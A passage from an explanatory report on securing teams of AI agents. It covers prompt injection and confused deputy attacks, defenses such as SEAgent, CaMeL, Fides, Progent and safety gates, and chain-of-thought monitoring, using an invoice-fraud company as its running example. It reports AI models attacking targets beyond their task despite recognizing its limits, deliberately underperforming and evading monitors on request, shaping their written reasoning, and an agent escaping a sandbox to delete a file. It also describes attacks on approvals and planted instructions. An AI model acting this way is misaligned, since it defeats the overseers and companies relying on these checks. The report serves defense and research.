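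| An unfiltered database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unfiltered agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

In the smart-lock case, the path runs from the unfiltered search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. This path matches the last policy, so the door stays shut even though the lock agent is trusted and has permission to open it.

After each round of work, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' working contexts. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round would make an unrelated request in the next look like an attack. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted in one round could take effect in the next with no trace of its origin. When a later task needs earlier material, a language model selects old entries without rewriting them, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph.

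The invoice company could not adopt these policies unchanged. Every invoice arrives from outside, so if the mailbox is labeled "unfiltered" and the payment tool is highly sensitive, SEAgent would refuse every payment it could trace to an invoice. The company would again have to treat an entry as trusted once the Memory keeper approved it, and SEAgent would then accept the false account number too.

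### How well SEAgent worked

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of simulated attacks. In InjecAgent, which has 80 tools, attacks through tool results succeeded against an unprotected agent in 7% to 46% of cases, depending on the kind of harm, and attacks through poisoned database text succeeded in 50% to 80%. In AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and chat, attacks succeeded in 39% of cases overall. SEAgent reduced all of these rates to 0%. Its policies intervened about as often as the attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, so the policies probably stopped the attacks, rather than extra caution in the model.

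A rival system, IsolateGPT, gives each tool its own isolated model under a central planning model. It stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but when poisoned database text reached the central planner, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded. Isolating the tools gave little protection once an attacker could write to the planner's context.

The 0% figure does not cover confused deputy attacks. The researchers found no large collection of such attacks and demonstrated the defense only on the smart-lock case. The policy is simple enough that it should block similar paths, but nobody has measured how often real teams produce paths it misses.

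The evidence on SEAgent's usefulness is mixed. On 214 ordinary tasks rewritten as single requests, it did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, and somewhat worse on tasks with two. It wrongly blocked only two of the 214. On the original conversations, which used its memory component, it averaged 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. The SEAgent paper calls this difference modest, but on two-tool tasks the score fell from 74% to 50%.

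Teams of five and nine agents completed more tasks overall with SEAgent than without protection, and used about a third fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. But the researchers skipped labelling and policy enforcement in this test because another model was simulating the tools. The result therefore shows that the memory component can reduce token use, but not how much legitimate teamwork the policies would block.

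SEAgent also depends on some large assumptions:

- The labels are correct, and they do not change while the agents work.
- The tools come from a trusted supplier.
- Agents exceed their permissions only when hostile text from outside prompts them to.
- The policies cover every dangerous path, because SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy.

Under the last assumption, SEAgent allows any action that no policy covers, whereas an empty cell in the access matrix means no access. This default makes SEAgent easier to install because engineers don't have to describe every legitimate action, but a harmful action can go through if they forget to write a policy for it. A user who answers a warning with "always allow" also creates a permanent exception.

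### CaMeL: plan first, read afterwards

SEAgent lets an agent read untrusted text and then restricts what that agent may do. Another approach keeps the text away from the model that plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this approach to Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern and names CaMeL and Fides as two systems that use it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that divides work between two models and an interpreter. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts what the plan needs from untrusted material such as emails. The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the policies before each tool call. An instruction in an email can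 mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the plan. According to the survey, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with little reduction in completed tasks.

The plan can still be correct when the data it uses is false. Ji and colleagues gave CaMeL a homeowner's request to give door access to her daughter, whose identification number was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different number, so CaMeL gave the attacker access. The invoice fraud works the same way, because "pay this supplier the amount due" is the right plan and only the account number is wrong.

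The survey, by contrast, says CaMeL's policies block this kind of substitution, such as a changed recipient address. Both accounts can be true because the outcome depends on the policy. If the policy requires the identification number to come from a trusted source, the attack fails, but so does the homeowner's request, because the number appears only in the message.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out the advantage of checking the origin of data at each call. A system that only decides whether an agent may send email cannot stop a plausible email that contains secrets. The paper also criticizes CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python. Some features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, so the paper recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

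### Fides: labels that travel with the data

A fixed plan doesn't suit every task. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data is. Forwarding three emails is data independent, but completing today's items on a to-do list isn't, because the planner has to know what the items are. They developed a system called Fides at Microsoft to handle more tasks of both kinds safely.

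Every piece of data in Fides has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The simplest versions are trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. More detailed labels list who could have written the data and who may read it. When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

- writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)
- readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

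Under the second line, a model's output gets the combined label of everything in its working context, which is the same rule Liu applies to summaries.

Before a tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. It may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy, which protects confidentiality, limits what a hijacked agent can leak but does not prevent prompt injection.

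Fides keeps one untrusted email from blocking most of an agent's later actions by hiding the email's text from the planning model. It stores the text in a named variable and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. A policy can then require the agent to choose a message's recipient based on trusted data, while letting the message itself contain untrusted text. Fides hides a result only if it would worsen the label of the planner's context, so the planner can still read everything else.

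If the planner needs a fact from a hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no. A one-word answer can't carry an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. But the answer itself can still be manipulated. If the invoice company's Planner asks only whether an invoice is genuine, a fraudster just needs to turn the answer into "yes".

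With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides, so hiding the text was not enough to stop them. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Without any checks, Fides completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because of its extra machinery.

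Fides's secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who sees which tools an agent calls may still infer a secret, as a supplier might guess from a delayed payment that the company is investigating it. Preventing this would require forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Fides also assumes that the user's messages and the agent's set-up are trustworthy, and it does not correct a model that misunderstands trusted data.

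### What a checker gains from the reasoning record

SEAgent, CaMeL and Fides all look for bad influences from outside the agent. If an agent goes wrong without such influence, there is no untrusted text to find, so a checker has to look at the agent's own reasoning and actions.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads this reasoning and flags suspicious behavior. The system can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review. Reading the reasoning is useful partly because it may reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its final answers.

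A record of an agent's reasoning can show whether the agent recognized a limit before exceeding it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, in simulated computer networks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its task. Its reasoning often showed that it had recognized the task's limits before it exceeded them. A log of tool calls could show only that it had exceeded them. A company would respond differently to an agent that misunderstood a limit than to one that understood and ignored it.

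OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior, such as deception. The study found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they reason for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its answers also improved monitorability.

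Letting other agents read the Planner's record can expose restricted information and spread injected text. The Planner writes the record from everything in its working context, so by Fides's rule only a party entitled to read all of those sources should see it. When the Checker reads the record, the text enters its working context too, so an injected sentence that the Planner has copied into its reasons could mislead both agents. The company could reduce the second risk by having a separate model without tools read the record and return one of a few fixed verdicts.

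### Why the record may not show what drove the action

The reasoning record is text that the model produces, and the model's internal calculations can influence an action without appearing in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that reading the record is "not a panacea". How much models leave out in practice has changed quickly.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could rarely shape their reasoning on request. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. Six months later, in a test on reasoning records of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases. Financial Express gives 16.1% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful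 simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that the worrying results came largely from tests that asked for evasion. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, although the findings on monitoring are unfavorable to the company. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

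Changes in model design could make reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that can run text through the same layers of a model repeatedly, so the model does more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

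OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, could increase control over what the model writes, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Their earlier study found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. The two results don't strictly conflict, because greater control gives a model the means to hide something but doesn't show that it will.

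A record that reveals a problem is therefore much better evidence than one that reveals none. The invoice company's Checker should refuse a payment if the Planner's reasons mention a false account. If the reasons look innocent, the Checker still has to compare the request with the supplier's entry and the safety rules before approving it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly describes monitoring of both reasoning and actions as one of four layers of protection for OpenAI's models, so that no single safeguard has to catch everything.

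### Why a developer may hide the record from training graders

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader also reads the model's reasoning and penalizes any sign of cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the grader misses the unmentioned cheating, it rewards both equally.

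Letting a grader read a model's reasoning therefore also gives it an indirect form of write permission, because its scores shape how the model will reason in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the accompanying guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. A separate live monitoring system would look for misbehavior and could pause a run. However, graders that can't see the reasoning may reward bad behavior that it would have exposed.

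A developer can give graders access to a model's reasoning by accident, even when it has a strong reason to prevent this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how this happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI examined whether the access had damaged monitorability, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

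The invoice company would face a smaller version of the problem if it trained the Planner on the Checker's past decisions. The Checker reads the Planner's reasons, so training on its approvals would reward reasons that look good to it. To avoid this, the company could train the Planner only on scores from a grader that sees only the payment request and its outcome.

The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage. The company's matrix is too permissive because "write" lets the Planner revise its reasoning record after a payment has gone wrong. The Planner should be able to add to the record but not change or delete existing entries.

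## How does a safety gate work, and how much does it stop?

A checker that reads the Planner's reasons may notice a bad payment, but it can prevent the payment only if the payment tool waits for the checker's decision. A safety gate is a reference monitor for tool calls, and it makes the tool wait for that decision.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured such a gate on commands and file operations. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate judges it, an executor runs it if the gate approves, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. In the invoice team, the Planner drafts and the Payer executes. The Checker also judges requests, but it is a language model, so suppose the company adds a policy gate with fixed rules in front of the payment tool.

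### One payment, step by step

The following steps illustrate how the €4,200 payment to the paper supplier could pass through this gate. They combine Jing's design with one from *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026).

1. The Payer submits a typed request, which is a form with fixed fields for the operation, supplier, account number, amount and invoice number. The gate can compare these values directly, without interpreting a sentence or a line of code.
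2. The gate checks the form against the rules. The amount must not exceed €10,000, the Checker must have approved the request, and the account number must come from a source the company trusts.
3. The gate allows the payment, refuses it or asks a human. If the human doesn't answer in time, the gate refuses. It logs the verdict and the reason.
4. If the verdict is "allow", the gate issues a signed approval token, which is a capability for this payment. In AgentCap's sample banking rules, a token for a transfer expires after 30 seconds and covers one call.
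5. The executor checks the token's signature and expiry time, whether it belongs to the Payer, and whether anyone has used it. Then it makes the payment and logs the outcome.

AgentCap logs each decision in the same code that makes it, so a programmer can't add a decision and forget to log it. It also logs refusals, because an agent that keeps making forbidden requests may be looking for a gap in the rules. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every refusal. After two refusals the agent can no longer write to anything, and after three it loses all its permissions.

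These settings are strict. A normal action closes only 1% of the distance between the score and 1, so an agent needs about 79 normal actions to recover from one refusal. The sample banking rules require a score of at least 0.8 for a transfer, so one mistaken refusal would stop the Payer from paying anyone until it had completed about 79 normal actions.

### Refusing by default and failing closed

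A gate needs a default for requests that its rules don't cover. A default-deny gate blocks them, while SEAgent allows them.

The gate must also handle its own failures, such as a missing rule file or a log it can't write to. A gate *fails closed* if it refuses everything it can't check properly. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) applies this to timeouts and malformed records, which must lead to a specified failure state and never to a default approval. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the gate also refuses a call if a protected field contains a value of the wrong type or text from an untrusted source.

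*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a simulated airline booking system. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, so a programming error in the check doesn't block legitimate work. That may be reasonable when staff can easily reverse a mistake, but it would be dangerous for payments, because anyone who found a request that crashed the check could get money out.

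A gate designed to fail closed does not always do so. Jing deliberately broke the system in 32 ways, for example by corrupting the rule file, and the gate failed closed in 87.5% of the tests. Failing closed can also hide faults. A programming error in Jing's gate made two kinds of request crash every time, and the gate turned each crash into a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it had stopped working.

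### An approval should cover one exact action, once

Jing's first version attached each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file, change the file and have the executor run the new version. Jing tried seven variations of this attack on a decoy file, and two of them deleted it.

The corrected gate computes a digital fingerprint of the file it approves. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so the executor computes it again just before running the file to detect any change. After the correction, none of the seven attacks ran. In the wider benchmark, which included 31 attacks on approvals, adding the executor's check raised the share of these attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

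Another defect let agents reuse an approval. The system blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts before the fix and all of them afterwards. The executor now records that an approval has been used, so a failure elsewhere in the system can't make it valid again.

Both rules matter for invoices. If an approval covered only "a payment to the paper supplier", the Payer could change the account number or the amount after the check. If the approval were reusable, the Payer could pay the same invoice twice. This could happen even if the Payer hadn't been hijacked, since it might retry after a slow response from the bank. AgentCap's token lists the action and the resource but not the recipient or the amount, so the token alone would not reveal a changed account number. The design relies on trusted software to pass on the same call that the gate checked.

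A valid signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether the rules permit the action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this with a team of four agents in which an attacker controlled the Validator. The Validator forged approvals for 24 unsafe tasks. With no further check, the Executor carried out all 24. When the Executor required a signed token and also checked each action against a separate policy, it carried out none.

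The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key. Signed tokens alone no longer stopped any unsafe actions, but the policy check alone still stopped them all. That comparison used a single run of 60 tasks, and the researchers based the policy on the same labels they used for scoring. A policy written without those labels also stopped every unsafe action in the main tests, although the same group wrote it. The invoice company's executor should therefore check the rules again itself, in case someone has stolen the key.

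### Keeping the rules and the log out of reach

An agent that can edit the rules can permit itself anything, and one that can edit the log can hide what it did. Jing therefore keeps the gate, the rule file, the log and the auditor outside the area the agent can write to. Fingerprints of the gate and the rules, also stored outside that area, reveal any later change.

An agent might find a command that the gate fails to recognize as an edit, so the operating system also has to protect these files. Jing discovered this by accident while testing without that protection, when two attack commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from later runs.

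A log can also lose entries without any attack. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A team of five agents would run into this problem in ordinary use, and a missing entry could look as if somebody had removed it.

### How much Jing's gate stopped

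Jing wrote 313 test cases and finalized them before evaluating any version of the system. They consist of 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults. The main measure of attack success covers 117 of the 122 disguised operations, because the other five could not have run on any system.

Jing compared eight variants with increasing protection. These five show most of the progression:

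| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the fingerprint check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Another variant accepted only typed requests and let through 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of the attacks could be expressed in that form.

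The *sandbox* in the last row is an operating-system restriction on what a program can access. It acts when the program tries to change a file, so unlike a text rule, it doesn't have to recognize every way an agent might word a forbidden operation. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had passed everything else. Jing points out that quoting only the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% would therefore credit the gate for attacks that the operating system stopped.

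The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behavior. Jing also ran 94 of the attack commands against the real sandbox, and 66 of them gave a usable result. Five took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The model had also predicted five successes, but none of them was among the five that occurred, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the model is accurate. Three of the actual successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and leftover files from the test spoiled the fourth result. In the fifth, the agent escaped the sandbox and deleted a file on a different disk volume.

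The evidence that the sandbox helps is stronger than the evidence for the exact rate. When Jing switched off the real sandbox, 45 of 88 commands that it had refused or might have refused changed from "refused" to "executed", and none changed the other way.

The sandbox also caused the refusals of harmless tasks, and the gate's own rules refused none. The model of the sandbox first refused 11 of the 54 harmless tasks, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The other six (11.1% of the 54) failed because the gate permitted work in a temporary folder and other places where the sandbox did not. A company could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

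The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who wrote both the system and the attacks and tested them on a single Windows computer. Most results record whether the system permitted an action, and Jing infers the damage from that. The study also leaves out agents that collude, a serious gap for a team like the invoice company's, where a hijacked Planner and a hijacked Checker could approve a payment together.

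### What happens with instructions alone

Jing also tested a simpler option, telling a model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

In these figures, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone may approve its own request. Astra let through every dangerous operation by this measure, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. With an attentive human to answer, the instruction would have worked better than the 78.1% figure indicates. Jing applies the same assumption to the gate, so the assumption doesn't favor the gate. However, the models judged a smaller sample of cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

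The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, a model gave the same verdict in all five runs for only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. A gate with fixed rules always gives the same verdict for the same request and records.

### Progent: rules written for each task

Jing's rules stay the same for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can narrow its rules for each task. A rule allows or forbids calls to a tool with particular arguments, such as "allow messages to Alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent refuses any call that matches no rule.

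Few users would write new rules for every task, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. A *solver*, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old rules *P* allow, Progent applies new rules *P*′ automatically only if

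*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The new rules can therefore remove permissions without approval, but someone must approve any addition. The approval requirement addresses a risk that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes, in which hostile text in a tool's results causes the model to loosen the rules. In the tests, only 6% of proposed changes added permissions.

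In the latest version of the paper, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with Progent as without it. The researchers set Progent to approve every added permission in these tests to imitate a careless user. The results are impressive for a worst case, but they don't measure the protection that the solver adds when a user refuses a permission. In a separate test, a careful human reviewed the rules and every addition, and no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

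Progent also worked on a team with one coordinator and six specialist agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The whole team shared one set of rules. Progent can give each agent its own rules, which would suit the invoice company better, but the researchers didn't test this.

An outside test of Progent was less favorable. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model that both did the tasks and wrote the rules. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. The researchers work for a company and were comparing Progent with their own gate, so they had an interest in the result. Still, they explain the remaining successful attacks well. Twelve of the 16 came from two requests to pay a bill. Neither request gave the account number, so a rule based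 on the request couldn't specify where the money should go.

Their own gate derives its rules from a written policy. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. No attacker received any money in their banking tests, and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the gate in place. But the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. In 8 of 288 attacks, it allowed an unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before.

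The invoice company would see both kinds of error. This rule would stop a payment to the fraudster's new account number, but it would also stop the first payment to every new supplier and any payment to a supplier that had really changed banks. The company could send those cases to the duty officer. It would still need another rule to match each payment to a particular invoice, because a hijacked agent could otherwise overpay a familiar supplier.

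### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

A fixed rule works well when the answer is already in the company's records. It can check whether a payment is below the limit, whether the account number matches and whether the Checker has approved the request. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision, without calling a language model.

The rule can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues used four fixed checks to stop an airline agent from breaking booking policy, and the share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One check was right all 161 times it refused an action, but another was right in only 5% of its refusals. Because overall results can improve even when one check is usually wrong, a company should count each rule's mistakes separately.

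Rules that a model derives from a written policy need particular care. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user had been authenticated. When they skipped their automatic checks for such defects, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a shop could not work. Automatic checks find only some errors, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that rules which run correctly may still omit an exception or rely on a wrong description of a tool.

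Agents also complete far fewer tasks under fixed rules when they have to find out for themselves whom to contact or what to change. With Yu and colleagues' gate, the agent completed 70.0% of ordinary travel tasks, compared with 75.0% without it. In a workplace chat system, where many legitimate targets appeared only in messages the agent had to read, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. No attack succeeded there, but the agent failed too often for most companies to keep using it.

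A gate that is a language model can judge things that can't be determined from the records. The Checker could notice that an invoice describes goods nobody ordered, or that the Planner's reasons don't support the payment. However, it reads the same kind of text that misleads other agents, and it may make the same errors.

A model-based gate can also refuse too many legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues put forged approvals into documents read by their model-based Validator. It approved no unsafe tasks, but it refused 49.1% of the legitimate ones. When they added another model to remove the forged claims first, wrong refusals fell to 7.4%, but the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks. The separate policy check stopped all of those, so the team could reduce wrong refusals without letting an unsafe action through.

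Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with a model that read the whole conversation before each change to an airline booking. With a strong model, the two approaches completed similar shares of tasks, but simulations took 74% longer on average with the model than with fixed rules. With a smaller model running on the company's own computers, only 16% of tasks succeeded in all five attempts, half the share that did with fixed rules. A company that uses a model as its gate therefore has to retest the gate whenever it changes the model.

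The two kinds of gate can work together if the company decides in advance which one prevails. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model can never override a refusal by the fixed rules. Under this arrangement, the invoice company's Checker could refuse a suspicious payment that the rules permit, but it could not release a payment that the rules forbid, even if an argument in an invoice persuaded it to. The company would have to accept wrong refusals from both gates and give the duty officer time to sort them out.

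## Are fixed roles enough for AI agents?

A gate can enforce only the permissions someone has chosen. The invoice company chose them by role, so the Researcher has the same permissions on every run, whatever its purpose. Fixed roles take few resources and are easy to check, but the permissions an agent needs can change several times within one task.

### What roles do well and badly

A company that assigns its 60 agents to five fixed roles has only five sets of permissions to review. An auditor can use this short list to see which agents can move money and whether any role may both request and approve a payment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping a register of agents, tying each agent to a role, and refusing access to any agent that isn't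 on the register.

The same agencies warn that fixed role checks often miss the context in which an agent acts. In their example, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity.

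This organization reviewed the permissions only once, a mistake it could correct without giving up roles. Its other mistake was to give the agent one set of permissions wide enough for all its work. That is harder to correct, because a narrower set would block some legitimate tasks. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment, but they don't answer the question.

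### One correction under four schemes

Suppose the company has to correct the paper supplier's bank account number in shared memory (an illustration). The Researcher proposes the correction, and the Memory keeper still has to approve it. The request could arise in three ways:

- **Confirmed change:** The employee who manages the supplier phones to confirm the new number, and asks the Researcher to enter it.
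- **Hidden instruction:** The mail system starts a run to record an invoice, and a sentence in the invoice tells the Researcher to change the number.
- **Deceived manager:** A fraudster emails the manager, who believes the message and asks the Researcher to enter the false number.

The company could decide whether to let the proposal through under any of four schemes:

| Scheme | The company's rule | Confirmed change | Hidden instruction | Deceived manager |
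|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | Researchers may propose changes to supplier records | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Attributes | A new account number needs a phone confirmation on file | allowed | refused | refused |
| Relationships | The request must come from the supplier's own manager | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Task grant | The run must be for correcting this supplier's details | allowed | refused | allowed |

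The fixed role takes almost no work to run because the permission is already in the matrix. But it is too broad, because a hijacked Researcher can propose a new account number for every supplier. Narrower roles would help, but a company with 300 suppliers would need 300 roles to limit each correction to one supplier. Administrators would then have to switch roles on and off as requests arrived, which amounts to issuing task grants by hand.

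*Attribute-based access control* decides from facts about the agent, the data and the circumstances. The company's rule might be:

allow if job(*agent*) = "supplier records" and confirmed_by_phone(*new number*) = true

One such rule covers all 300 suppliers and any the company adds later. Booth and colleagues list a standard for this, Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies as a graph of users, objects and their attributes. They consider it suitable for agents partly because events can trigger changes to the policy.

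The work moves from assigning permissions to keeping the attributes accurate. Whoever can write to the confirmation field can satisfy the rule, so the field needs its own column in the matrix, and the Researcher must not be able to write to it. Audits also become harder, because an auditor has to evaluate the rule against the current data to find out who can change an account number today. The scheme fails when an attribute is wrong, for example if the manager confirms the account number by calling the phone number in the fraudster's email.

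*Relationship-based access control* decides access by how the parties are connected. The monitor checks for a chain from the Researcher's run to the manager who started it, and from that manager to the supplier. The hidden instruction fails this check because the mail system, rather than a manager, started its run. The company has to keep its map of relationships current, or an employee who has moved to another department can still change her old suppliers' details. It also has to limit how far trust extends along a chain. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first.

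### Permission for one task

A *task grant* gives an agent permissions for a single piece of work and then expires. This fits zero trust, a security approach in which no component is assumed to be trustworthy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, recommend basing access on what the task requires and how far the system has verified the agent.

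The most detailed design here comes from Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network security company Cloudflare. Somebody writes a template for each kind of task, such as "correct a supplier's bank details". When a person or a scheduled program starts a task, the software calculates the most the agent may do:

ceiling = *T* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*

*T* is what the template allows, *P* is what the person or program that starts the task may do, *S* is what the agent service may do, and *O* is what the company and the data's owner permit. A grant might let the Researcher propose one change to the paper supplier's account number within the next ten minutes. The system refuses anything the grant doesn't mention. Because *P* is part of the calculation, an employee who may not change bank details can't get the Researcher to change them for her, which blocks one form of the confused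 deputy problem.

This scheme keeps roles as *S*. A grant can only narrow a role, so the Researcher's role has to include every permission that any of its tasks might need. For example, the Researcher currently can't read shared memory, but it might need to see the old entry to correct it. The company would have to add read permission to the role and rely on the templates to withhold it from every other task.

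Giving the Researcher this access is risky because it also deals with outsiders. Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" addresses this by removing permissions after specified events and never restoring them during the same task. If the Researcher asks for the supplier's entry, the software can withhold it until every enforcement point confirms that it has blocked outside email. Work that needs the lost permission has to start as a new task, with restrictions on any protected data it brings along.

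The number of templates grows with the number of task types, not the number of runs. People still have to write the templates, and Silverlock acknowledges that they may grant too much to avoid support requests. His design therefore compares each template with the activity logs. If agents never use a permission, the system suggests removing it, and if tasks often fail when a request is refused, it suggests adding one. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and changes apply only to future tasks. The logs need careful reading, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for rare emergencies.

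Task grants fail when the task is based on false information. The deceived manager starts a proper correction task, so the grant gives the Researcher the permission the fraudster needs. A grant could also fail when the manager hasn't been deceived, if the Researcher takes the number from an email that someone has tampered with. Writing the new number into the grant would prevent this, provided the manager has the right one.

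*The Agent Access Model* is a design proposal, so the best evidence for task grants comes from tests of Progent. Its task-specific rules stopped most attacks but worked poorly when a request to pay a bill didn't include the account number. The invoice company would do best to combine the schemes. The role would set the outer limit, each task would have its own grant, and an attribute rule would cover bank details, because a mistake there costs the most.

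### Should permission control what an agent reveals?

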